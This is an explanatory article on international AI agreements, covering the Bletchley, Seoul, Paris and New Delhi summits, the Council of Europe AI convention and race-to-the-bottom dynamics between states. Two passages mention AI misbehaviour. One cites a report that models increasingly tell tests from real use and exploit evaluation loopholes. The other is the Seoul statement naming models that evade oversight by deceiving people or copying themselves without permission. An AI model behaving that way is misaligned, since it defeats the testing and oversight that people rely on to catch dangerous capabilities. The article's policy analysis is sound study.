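# International AI Standards and Cooperation, and the Race to the Bottom When Some States Decline Limits

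## What an international AI agreement is, and what a race to the bottom means

In an international AI agreement, governments, sometimes together with companies, accept common rules or aims for building and using artificial intelligence. Governments have made a number of these agreements since 2023, including the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risks from a November 2023 summit in Britain. Nearly all are voluntary. Limits are hardest to agree on for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because a government may value a lead in that technology more than a shared rule about it.

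People fear that if governments fail to agree, a race to the bottom could follow. In such a race, each party weakens its rules or precautions because others have done so or might, and all end up worse off. A single holdout (a state that declines to join an agreement or accept its limits) could start one, and so could the expectation of a holdout.

### What each kind of agreement obliges a state to do

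A technical standard is a specification or procedure that a standards body publishes and that people can use to check a product or an organisation. According to the International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide*, which the US Commerce Department publishes for exporters, governments impose technical regulations, while compliance with standards is voluntary. Standards still gain some force indirectly, because members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have promised to base their technical regulations on international standards where relevant ones exist, unless a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as national security. A government that thinks another has broken this promise can take the dispute to the WTO. But because the promise is meant to keep trade open, it restrains governments whose product rules are stricter than necessary and doesn't require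 a government to have any rules.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a state or company that creates no legal duty. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Zhipu.ai, promised to publish a safety framework, among other things. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) labels these promises "voluntary commitments". In 2025, sixty British lawmakers alleged a breach in an open letter, which accused Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, of releasing its model Gemini 2.5 Pro without key safety information, as Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. Publicity was the only sanction the lawmakers had, short of passing a law. Google told TIME that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK government's, had checked the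 model.

Governments also make non-binding promises to each other, usually as political declarations. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that clarifies and develops international law, is now trying to define these agreements. Its drafting committee settled on provisional wording in 2026. *Non-legally binding international agreements*, by the committee's chair (Fife, 2026), describes a written agreement between states or international organisations that "as such does not create any rights or obligations" under international law. The committee used the word "participants" instead of "parties". The words "as such" leave room for indirect legal effects, since a declaration may later help to interpret a treaty or have force under a country's domestic law. A state that ignores a declaration damages its reputation and loses goodwill.

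Intention separates a binding agreement from a declaration. US federal regulations count a text as an international agreement only if the parties intend it to be legally binding, and not merely to have political effect. Some kinds of cooperation need that intention. In a submission to the International Law Commission, the US government listed as examples the allocation of intellectual property, duties to pay costs, and immunities for personnel working in another country. Immunities probably matter for AI, because it would be hard to send inspectors abroad under a declaration alone.

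The name on the document settles nothing. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, "whatever its particular designation". States often take on a treaty's duties in stages. A representative signs, and from then until ratification the state must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it makes clear that it will not join. Ratification is the act that establishes its consent to the full duties. Once the treaty is in force, each party must perform it in good faith and may not plead its own domestic law as an excuse. If one party breaks the treaty, the convention allows for suspending or ending it in consequence. That is an awkward remedy for an agreement whose whole value lies in mutual restraint: cancelling a limit on AI because a rival broke it brings on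 the race that the limit was meant to prevent. (The threat of cancellation may still deter.)

Under the same convention, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without that state's consent, so a state breaks no law by declining to join. A treaty rule can still come to bind outside states if it becomes customary international law.

One treaty on AI exists so far. The Council of Europe (2026), a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, calls its convention on AI, human rights and democracy the first legally binding treaty of its kind. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from the organisation's members, according to Wahl, in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. In October 2026, two years after the convention opened for signature, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial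 Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and a single ratification, by the European Union, so the convention was not in force.

A binding agreement can still be lenient. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, describe hard law as precise and legally binding, with some authority delegated to a third party, and observe that states often prefer to soften one or more of those features. The European convention is soft in this sense for private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's main obligations to them, while Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures". Defenders of such looseness usually argue that it brings in countries that would otherwise stay out, as supporters of the 2015 Paris climate agreement say of the United States and China. *Soft law in the Paris Climate Agreement* disputes this defence, arguing that non-binding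 national targets have made the agreement less effective, though it also finds that studies comparing hard and soft obligations are inconclusive. It places more weight on precise duties and a working response to non-compliance, both of which a treaty can lack, than on whether obligations are binding.

### Two different races

People use "race to the bottom" for two processes that need separate evidence.

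One form of the race to the bottom is regulatory competition, in which governments loosen rules to attract or keep companies and investment. The European Union felt this pressure while writing the AI Act, its general law on AI. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) recounts that policymakers and firms feared strict disclosure duties would handicap Europeans against faster American and Chinese competitors. In a 2022 survey, half of AI startups expected the law to slow innovation in the EU, and 16% said they were considering halting AI development or moving abroad. Early drafts of the Act contained stringent demands that high-risk systems be explainable. The EU did pass the law, but Tran argues that these demands may turn out largely symbolic, because the final text allows disclosure only when "strictly necessary" and leaves the phrase undefined. A startup can tell a survey that it might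 leave without committing to anything, and it benefits if legislators believe the threat. The episode is therefore decent evidence that the drafters were under pressure, but poor evidence that companies would actually have left.

A safety race is a form of race to the bottom in which developers or states cut precautions to build a technology first. This can happen without any change in the law. The Gemini dispute is a possible case. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, warned in a statement accompanying the letter that if companies like Google treat their commitments as optional, the result could be "a dangerous race to deploy increasingly powerful AI without proper safeguards". The letter does not establish that rivalry delayed Google's safety report, which could have been late for more ordinary reasons.

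Either race can happen without the other, but they also intensify each other. Announcing a US Senate hearing in 2025, Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation (2025)* calls this line of argument the Regulation Sacrifice. It holds that getting ahead of the adversary matters above all, so a state should minimise any rule that might slow its own developers. A government that follows this argument loosens the law to help its companies win, whether or not any company was threatening to leave.

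Competition alone does not produce either race. Drug companies compete fiercely and lose money for every month a product is late, yet they seldom compete by skimping on safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum (2025)* attributes this to approval procedures that demand extensive testing before sale, to companies' liability when a drug does harm, and to doctors and patients who prefer medicines with a track record. AI has little of this so far, and its customers struggle to judge how safe a model is. A national regulator can also hold every drug maker in its market to the same minimum standard. No authority has that power over governments, so they use international agreements to try to set a minimum standard by consent.

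### Why a state may refuse a limit it wants others to keep

The most obvious reason for a state to decline a limit on AI is that the limit takes money and time from its own developers now, while the benefit, such as a lower chance of a future accident, is uncertain and spread across the whole world.

That spread invites free riding. Suppose ten countries share a fishing ground, and each can take an extra catch worth 100 to its own fleet. Each extra catch does 200 of damage to future stocks, shared equally, so every country loses 20. Whatever the others do, a country is therefore 80 better off overfishing than holding back. But if all ten overfish, each gains 100 and loses 200. Each is thus tempted to break a quota that all of them sincerely want, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. A country that overfishes while the others hold back is a free rider, because it benefits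 from their restraint without restraining itself. A quota will hold only if someone monitors the catches and cheating is likely to bring a penalty greater than 80.

Some agreements need no inspectors and hardly need a treaty, because anyone who breaks them ends up worse off. Countries may disagree over which side of the road to drive on, but once they have chosen, a driver who uses the other side meets oncoming traffic. Many technical standards work like this. If every developer labels AI-generated images in the same machine-readable format, a developer who invents another format mostly harms itself.

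A limit on how powerful a model may be, or on how fast anyone may build one, looks more like the fishing quota, though the problem may be less severe. If each government fears an accident more than it values being first, each would rather hold back as long as it trusts the others to do so, and they lack only that trust. Which of these situations governments are in depends on what they believe about the technology, and the wording of an agreement cannot change that.

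Fear of a rival's lead is a separate motive from free riding. A free rider hopes that others will comply while it does not. A state that fears its rival might comply if the rival did, but thinks that restraining only itself would leave it worse off than having no agreement. Distrust makes this fear worse because the rival's signature then offers little reassurance. Tran argues that the United States and China cannot credibly verify each other's AI capabilities or commitments, partly because even someone with full access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) may be unable to trace why it produces a given output.

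Some states wait to commit. Tran describes South Korea, Singapore and India as countries with real technical capacity and ties to both great powers, for which committing early is risky. They do not yet know which rules will become the global norm or which alignment will secure their access to chips and markets, and a wrong choice could be hard to undo.

A state may also decline because it thinks the risk is small or the proposed rule is bad. This possibility is easy to miss in discussions of races and dilemmas, which assume that all states want the limit and differ only in how much they would give up for it. A government that sincerely disagrees doesn't see itself as free riding, since it sees no benefit in other states' restraint. Cruz's remark could come from someone who would welcome strict rules if China had them too, or from someone who thinks European-style regulation is a mistake anywhere.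 Payments or trade benefits may win over a state that objects to the burden, and verification, the means by which parties check that others are keeping an agreement, may win over one that distrusts its rival. Neither does much to persuade a state that doubts the risk or the rule. Governments also often have good reason to state a motive other than their real one.

### Whose refusal matters most

The United States and China matter far more than other countries for limits on frontier AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* places both at the forefront of development. In late 2026, the strongest public models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers make the best models with downloadable weights, which are some months behind. Of the sixteen companies that made the Seoul commitments, nine are American and one is Chinese.

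The number of signatures can therefore be a misleading measure of how much frontier AI development an agreement covers. Albania, Andorra, Iceland, Montenegro and San Marino have all signed the European convention, and if those five ratified it, they could bring it into force even though it would cover no frontier developer. The Dutch Treaty Database lists the United States as having signed but not ratified, and does not list China. Smaller states matter more in regulatory competition, because developers could move to a country with lax rules and plenty of electricity.

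### What kinds of evidence there are

Agreement texts are the firmest evidence available, but they show only what governments were willing to promise. Formal models of racing show what follows from given assumptions, but the modeller chooses how much winning is worth and how bad a disaster would be, and those choices often largely determine the result. Experiments replace some of those assumptions with the behaviour of real people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment (2026)*, players responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. However, they were playing a stylised game, while a cabinet or company board has advisers, is bound by laws and has far more at stake.

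In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) found that 272 specialists placed competitive dynamics among the most severe AI risks of the next five years, but cautioned that such numbers summarise belief rather than real-world frequencies. The conduct of governments and companies is more direct evidence of a race to the bottom, but their motives are hard to judge from outside. A government that drops a rule may be doing so to compete, or may have decided that the rule was bad.

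Earlier agreements on fish, weapons or the climate show what states have managed before, but there are few of them and none covers anything that closely resembles AI. Their record also makes treaties look somewhat more effective than they are, because states tend to sign the ones they expect to keep easily. Studies of verification can establish what an inspector could in principle detect with access to chips, data centres and records, but not whether a rival government would ever grant that access, which is a political question.

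## What governments agreed in 2023

Governments issued most of their 2023 documents on advanced AI within about four weeks in October and November. China published a proposal on 18 October, and the United Nations announced an advisory body on 26 October. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, issued a code of conduct on 30 October. On 1 November, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on the Bletchley Declaration. Many early supporters of a US-led declaration on military AI also joined it in those weeks. None of these documents is a treaty, and some have less substance than others.

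### How China came to Bletchley Park

The British government called the summit to discuss frontier AI. About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The UK government's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but not Russia.

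Inviting China was controversial in Britain. Former prime minister Liz Truss wrote to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit, the South China Morning Post reported. China had accepted the invitation by 26 October, less than a week before the summit opened, according to LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023).

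Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, attended the first day, and China joined the declaration. The second day centred on a smaller meeting of leaders Britain described as "like-minded". Wu also attended that meeting, but Britain did not list him as a participant and he was missing from the group photograph. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) reports that his ministry disclosed his presence a day later. Sunak told reporters that those who opposed inviting China and those who thought it would never agree to anything had both been wrong.

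### What governments promised in the declaration

The United States and China were among the signatories of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. The declaration defines frontier AI as systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", covering highly capable general-purpose models and some narrower systems that could cause harm. It attributes the danger to deliberate misuse and to failures of control, in which a model does not do what people intended. It singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and refers to the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

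The definition changes as the technology advances. That suits a document meant to last, but it leaves no fixed threshold to check a model against, such as an amount of compute (the computing power used to train it) or a score on a test of dangerous abilities.

On frontier risks, the governments agreed to focus on building a shared scientific understanding and on writing their own risk-based policies, "collaborating as appropriate while recognising our approaches may differ". They also resolved to support a network of safety research and to meet again in 2024. They assigned developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing harmful capabilities, but only to a "context-appropriate" degree. They also agreed that countries should consider the importance of "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation, a phrase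 that a government could later quote to defend having very few rules.

The Bletchley Declaration uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times. One of these qualifies the promise to act, in which governments say they will work together to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks.

The declaration sets no threshold above which a model needs special treatment, and it creates no inspectors, reporting duty, penalties or permanent office. People at the summit discussed how to fill some of these gaps. By the British chair's account, several participants thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. Some suggested presuming certain models dangerous and requiring developers to prove them safe before release, and having governments test models early in training as well as at the end. Participants deferred these ideas to the next summits,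 in South Korea and France. The British summary does not attribute the ideas, or any objections to them, to named governments, so it is hard to tell whether a rival power, the companies or lack of time kept them out of the declaration.

### The narrower arrangement on testing

On 2 November a smaller group discussed testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the European Union: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom. It also lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and France's Mistral. China, Alibaba and Tencent are not listed.

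The British summary of the summit presents this as a deal on "state-led testing of the next generation of models before they are released", but the statement itself is weaker. In it, governments "recognise their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" on models developed in their own countries, under their own laws. They plan to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances", and to share results with countries where a model will be used if they can do so "safely, securely and appropriately". According to the summary, the companies agreed to support independent evaluation of their next models, but the statement only acknowledges that developers are responsible for devising and running safety tests. Neither document commits anyone to holding back a model that fails testing.

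Still, this group settled more than the larger one had the day before. It agreed that outsiders should test models before and after release, and that the tests should cover dangers to national security, public safety and society. Britain also launched an AI Safety Institute to do some of the work, so the arrangement had staff and a budget in at least one country.

### The scientific report

The summit's most lasting product was a report reviewing the science of frontier AI risks, which the countries present agreed to support. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, to chair it. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) limited the report to summarising existing research, with no new research or policy recommendations. A panel of experts from the participating countries would advise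 the writers. Mexico also supported the report, although it is not among the countries listed in the declaration.

An interim version appeared in May 2024, and the first full edition, named the International AI Safety Report, in January 2025. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) followed in February 2026. Twenty-nine countries nominated members of its advisory panel, as did the UN, the European Union and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries that does economic research and sets guidelines). The countries include China but no longer include the United States, where the leading AI developers are based. Researchers at American universities and institutes still helped to write the report.

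The second edition contains a finding that bears directly on the testing arrangement. Bengio and colleagues write that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected until after release. In 2023 the governments built their most concrete plan around a method that their own scientific report now describes as less dependable than before. (Better tests might restore it, and the plan did include research on testing.)

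Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. A shared report can narrow disagreements over the facts, which matters if some states decline limits because they doubt the risk, but governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept for a lead in AI.

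### What others agreed or proposed that year

The G7 started its Hiroshima Process on generative AI in May 2023, under Japan's presidency. In October it published guiding principles and a longer code of conduct. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) calls the code the flagship document of the process. The code lists eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, including assessing risks before and after release, publishing a model's capabilities and limits, protecting the model against theft, and helping users recognise AI-generated content. The G7 governments wrote these actions for developers and promised little about their own conduct. Participants at Bletchley expected the principles and code to "establish a baseline for developers at the forefront of AI".

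K4D's *Shaping the Future of AI* records the creation in May 2024 of a Friends Group through which countries outside the G7 can support the process. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for the code. Companies that choose to take part answer a common set of questions about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. Outsiders can then compare companies, though only on what each reports about itself.

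China's leader, Xi Jinping, presented the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Its safety proposals, that AI should stay under human control and that governments should test systems according to their level of risk, overlap with the Bletchley Declaration more than one might expect from a rival. The initiative also objected to exclusive groups and technological barriers that hold back other countries' AI, a day after the United States had tightened its export controls on advanced chips. It called for developing countries to have a bigger voice, and Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* reports that China's delegation repeated this point at Bletchley. Because China tied safety to access to technology from the beginning, a Western government that wants it to accept limits on frontier models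 should probably expect it to raise chip controls in the same conversation.

The UN advisory body, some forty experts whom Secretary-General António Guterres appointed to study how the world should govern AI, had no power over anyone. Its final report, in September 2024, recommended an international scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments. The General Assembly created both by a resolution of 26 August 2025, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes. The panel, co-chaired by Bengio, released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The UN then convened all 193 member states in Geneva for the dialogue's first session, as described in Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Although the advisory body had the least authority of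 those active in 2023, it has left the largest institutional legacy, at least as measured by members and meetings.

The United States first put forward its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, at a conference on military AI in The Hague. Supporters agree that armed forces should keep their use of AI within international law, put senior officials in charge of the most consequential systems, train the people who use them, test the systems throughout their working lives, and be able to shut down any system that behaves in unintended ways. The November version, which several dozen governments joined, omitted the February version's statement that humans should remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. China and Russia did not join. In February 2026, about a third of the countries at a later military AI summit agreed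 on a new declaration, but both the United States and China stayed out (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*).

### Grading the texts

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) offers a way to compare such different documents. It grades international arrangements on the same three features that Abbott and Snidal use to define hard law.

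Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds states, so that others can judge their conduct under international law. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines what a state must or must not do. Delegation is how much authority states have given third parties to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and possibly make further rules.

Each feature is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise, but delegates almost no authority. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, an East–West accord on security in Europe, was moderately precise but explicitly not binding. Abbott and colleagues give obligation the most weight and precision the least when they rank combinations of the three.

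The method deliberately leaves out how demanding a rule is and whether anyone obeys it, so a rule can get a high grade and have little effect. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally go 50 miles an hour. Telling them to "drive slowly" might slow them down, while a precise limit of 55 would not.

The grades below are judgements made with this method, and they compare the 2023 texts with international agreements in general.

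| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Wording or fact behind the grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Low | Low | Low | Governments will "as appropriate act" |
| Statement on testing | Low | Low to moderate | Low | Tests "before and after those models are deployed", but governments only "plan" to invest |
| Commission for the scientific report | Low | Moderate | Moderate, over facts only | Writers "will not make policy or regulatory recommendations" |
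| Hiroshima code of conduct | Low | Moderate | Low, slightly higher since 2025 | "Voluntary guidance"; the OECD now publishes companies' reports |
| China's initiative | None for other states | Low | Low | One government's proposal, which others may support |
| UN advisory body | None | Not applicable | Low | A mandate for "analysis and recommendations" |
| Military AI declaration | Low | Low to moderate | Low | Calls for "appropriate safeguards" that each state designs for itself |

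The Bletchley Declaration gets a low mark for obligation, even though no sentence in it disclaims legal force. Abbott and colleagues point out that lawyers presume significant agreements between states to be binding unless the parties indicate otherwise. The parties to the declaration did so by using the verbs "affirm", "resolve", "encourage" and "note", and by making no provision for ratification or entry into force. Abbott and colleagues also report that the US State Department treats vague undertakings with no criteria for performance as a frequent sign that states did not mean to be bound.

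The scheme's lowest grade for precision is for a rule so loose that it is "impossible to determine whether conduct complies". Nearly all of the Bletchley Declaration falls into this grade. For example, no one could establish that a government had failed to collaborate as appropriate. The promise to meet again in 2024 is the clear exception. The Hiroshima code is more precise because it lists actions that an outsider can look for, such as publishing a report on a new model, although it leaves developers a lot of freedom over what the report contains.

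Vague rules can work well when someone has the authority to make them specific. The original competition rules of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, were mostly imprecise, and its courts and institutions gradually turned them into a detailed body of law. None of the 2023 texts has a court or agency of that kind, so each government decides for itself what it promised. The scientific report comes closest to delegating authority, since its writers have full discretion over the content and the panel of government nominees gives only technical feedback. But the writers have authority only to describe risks, not to judge anyone's conduct.

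### A first step, or agreement bought by vagueness

Admirers of the Bletchley summit emphasise who signed its declaration. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) notes the headlines about the "remarkable feat" of getting China, the European Union and the United States to agree on a declaration when they agreed on little else. The British government told the UK Parliament that the signatories represented a majority of the world's population and economy. There is also a theoretical case for starting with a loose agreement. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that looser agreements are quicker and easier to reach, and give states time to learn about a problem before committing to a solution. However, they put less pressure on states to comply.

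*The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, is much more critical. It calls the declaration "a rather jumbled collection of commonplace platitudes" that adds nothing to existing principles from the OECD and UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. It says the testing arrangement might have more substance if companies really cooperate, and raises the question of what happens about China.

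The critics are right that the United States and China had endorsed a common text on AI before, since both accepted the G20's general principles in 2019. But those principles contain nothing like the Bletchley language on catastrophic harm and loss of control from the most capable models. Agreeing that such a danger exists has some value, but it falls well short of agreeing on what to do, and on that question the critics have the stronger argument.

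Defenders of the first-step reading can also cite the ozone agreements. In 1985 governments adopted a convention written largely in general language, and two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which set precise limits. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) examines the prospects for a framework convention on AI, a broad treaty that states fill in later with more specific agreements. Unlike any AI text of 2023, however, the ozone convention was legally binding from the start. Abbott and colleagues, who describe the ozone case, take no position on whether agreements generally harden over time, and they note that the whaling regime's level of legalisation has stayed roughly constant.

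At Bletchley, 29 signatories backed the first day's declaration, including China, but only 11 backed the more specific text on testing the next day, and China was not among them. This is limited evidence that vague wording made wide agreement possible, because Britain had reserved the second day for countries it considered like-minded. The deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had said beforehand that it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions. Reuters reported that China did not back the testing proposal and that its technology ministry declined to explain why. The documents don't show whether China refused or Britain never seriously wanted it to join. The military declaration fits the same pattern, since it lost its sentence on nuclear weapons before most of its supporters joined, but it is just as hard to interpret without knowing what the negotiators said to each other.

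The texts also don't show what governments did afterwards. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) points out that institutions' mandates and budgets determine whether anyone can carry out a commitment, and none of the 2023 documents commits a government to spending a particular sum. Governments have a decent record of keeping the specific promises. They met again in 2024, and the interim scientific report came out in time for that meeting, but these promises were easy to keep. The rest of the Bletchley Declaration is so loosely worded that a government could hardly break it, so years without a recorded breach are no evidence that the same governments would keep a limit that slowed down their own developers.

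## Later summits and treaties, and the states that declined

China joined the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023 but did not join the ministers' statement at the next summit, in Seoul. Nine months later, China signed the statement in Paris, while the United States and Britain refused. All three signed in New Delhi in February 2026. Different states have declined at different summits, so each refusal needs its own explanation.

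### Seoul: a plan to define severe risk

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration. The same ten countries had joined the testing arrangement at Bletchley, and they now added a statement of intent to build a network for research on AI safety.

The ministerial statement from the second day of the AI Seoul Summit (2024) went further. In it, 27 countries and the EU said they would try to identify thresholds at which a frontier model would pose a severe risk unless someone took precautions. They said a model could be this dangerous if it gave real help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Agreed thresholds would have filled a large gap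 in the Bletchley Declaration.

But ministers said only that they "plan to collaborate" on thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France. The Independent made this sound firmer by reporting that the countries would develop an internationally recognised threshold. Ministers also accepted a role in managing the risks of "commercially or publicly available" frontier models, which excludes any model a company keeps for its own use.

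China attended the ministers' meeting but was not part of the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). This is weak evidence that China objected to thresholds, because a government may leave an agreement unsigned for other reasons, and only its own explanation would make a refusal clear. Brazil and Ireland had also signed at Bletchley and did not sign in Seoul, while Mexico and New Zealand joined, and Ireland was presumably not protecting its freedom to build dangerous models.

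The summits' focus had already begun to widen by the Seoul meeting. Maeil Business Newspaper's *Global leaders adopt Seoul Declaration at AI Seoul Summit* described the governments' agreement on innovation and inclusiveness, as well as safety, as the summit's biggest achievement. Bletchley had focused only on safety. The leaders at Seoul called the three "interrelated goals", and the ministers' statement had separate sections on innovation and inclusivity, which covered matters such as small companies' access to AI and the energy it uses.

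### Paris: two refusals for different reasons

On 11 February 2025, about sixty governments, including those of China, India, Japan and Canada, signed the Paris summit's Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. They wanted to narrow the gap between countries with and without AI, avoid concentrated markets, protect jobs and limit environmental damage. On safety, they commended the two earlier summits and noted the resulting voluntary commitments, but set no thresholds for severe risk. Most of the governments that had planned in Seoul to work on such thresholds signed the statement without them, so the plan had stalled regardless of what the United States and Britain did.

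The United States declined to sign, and Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit against paralysing the technology with regulation (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). Vance said that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", and that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Tran reads the speech slightly differently, finding some support for guardrails but no commitment to transparency about how algorithms work.

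Vance's argument is an odd reason to refuse this particular statement, which regulated nobody, but it makes more sense as an objection to the rules such statements could lead to. If vague declarations tend to become rules, as defenders of the Bletchley approach hope, a government that dislikes those rules has good reason to refuse the declarations too.

The United States and Britain both declined to sign, but their stated reasons were nearly opposite. The Americans saw too much regulation coming. A British government spokesperson said that Britain agreed with much of the statement but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" in it, and thought it did not properly address "harder questions around national security".

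Britain's stated reason for declining may have been sincere. Within days, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and focused it more on crime and national security, which fits the reason it gave. But the reason also suited a government that wanted good relations with the three-week-old American administration, though Downing Street denied following the American lead.

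### New Delhi: more signatures, less about safety

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, and more than eighty countries and international organisations endorsed its declaration. Most of the declaration concerns access and development: spreading AI resources more widely, using AI in science, training workers, and making systems more efficient. Its new initiatives are voluntary, and the signatories only took note of many of them. The part on security describes trustworthy AI as a foundation for economic benefit and relies heavily on voluntary, industry-led measures.

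The New Delhi text is clearly weaker on safety than the Seoul text. The ministers in Seoul named specific dangerous abilities and planned to define thresholds for them, and the New Delhi text includes neither. The comparison with Paris is less clear because the Paris text had already dropped the thresholds. The United States refused to sign the Paris text but signed the New Delhi text a year later, though both demanded very little, so weaker demands alone don't explain its return.

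India's emphasis on AI as a source of growth probably mattered more, and it was close to what Vance had asked for in Paris. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who led the American delegation, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States endorsed the declaration anyway, presumably because it saw no global governance in the text.

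Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with what it had said in Paris. If it had objected there because national security was treated too thinly, it should have objected in New Delhi too. That makes it more likely that Britain was reluctant in 2025 to sign something Washington was refusing, though it may also have decided that a second public refusal wasn't worth the trouble.

### The treaty, and what it leaves out

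The Council of Europe's convention on AI requires parties to ensure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must get enough information to contest its decisions, and a way to complain. Each party must also assess risks and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

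The convention's exemptions are broad. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although it must still respect international law, including its human rights obligations. The convention does not cover national defence. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A ratifying state could probably let a company train a very dangerous model, or use one in its own intelligence service, without breaching the convention.

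Enforcement is also light, with no inspectors. Parties report on what they have done to a conference of all the parties, and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

Even so, governments have been slow to take on these duties. The United States and Britain signed the convention on the day it opened, 5 September 2024, but neither had ratified it by October 2026. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. Only the European Union has ratified it, and the EU does not count towards those three. Because of a waiting period, the convention would not have entered into force until 1 April 2027 even if the other four ratifications had arrived on 5 December 2026.

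China is missing from the list because it is not eligible to sign, so its absence is not a refusal. Until the convention is in force, only the Council's members, the EU and the outside states that helped to draft it may sign, and China did not help to draft it.

### China's case for a UN framework

China argues that governments should build a fair global system for AI through the United Nations, based on broad consensus. Jiang Chenghua, a vice-minister of commerce, made this case to G20 ministers in September 2026. Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026) reports that he wanted the UN to be the main channel for setting open, fair and non-discriminatory international AI standards. He described open-source AI as a way to close the digital gap between countries. He also cited Xi Jinping's call for countries to align their AI strategies, rules and technical standards so that a widely accepted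 framework could soon follow.

This argument appeals to countries that did not take part in the leaders' session at Seoul. It also suits China, whose companies lead in models with downloadable weights and which objects to American limits on chip exports. The argument may still be right about who deserves a say, even though it serves China's interests.

The UN's own AI bodies have modest roles so far. The scientific panel's forty experts summarise evidence but may not prescribe policy, the Global Dialogue is a forum for governments, and both deal only with non-military AI. The General Assembly created them without a vote, but in February 2026 it voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's members, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. An American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate.

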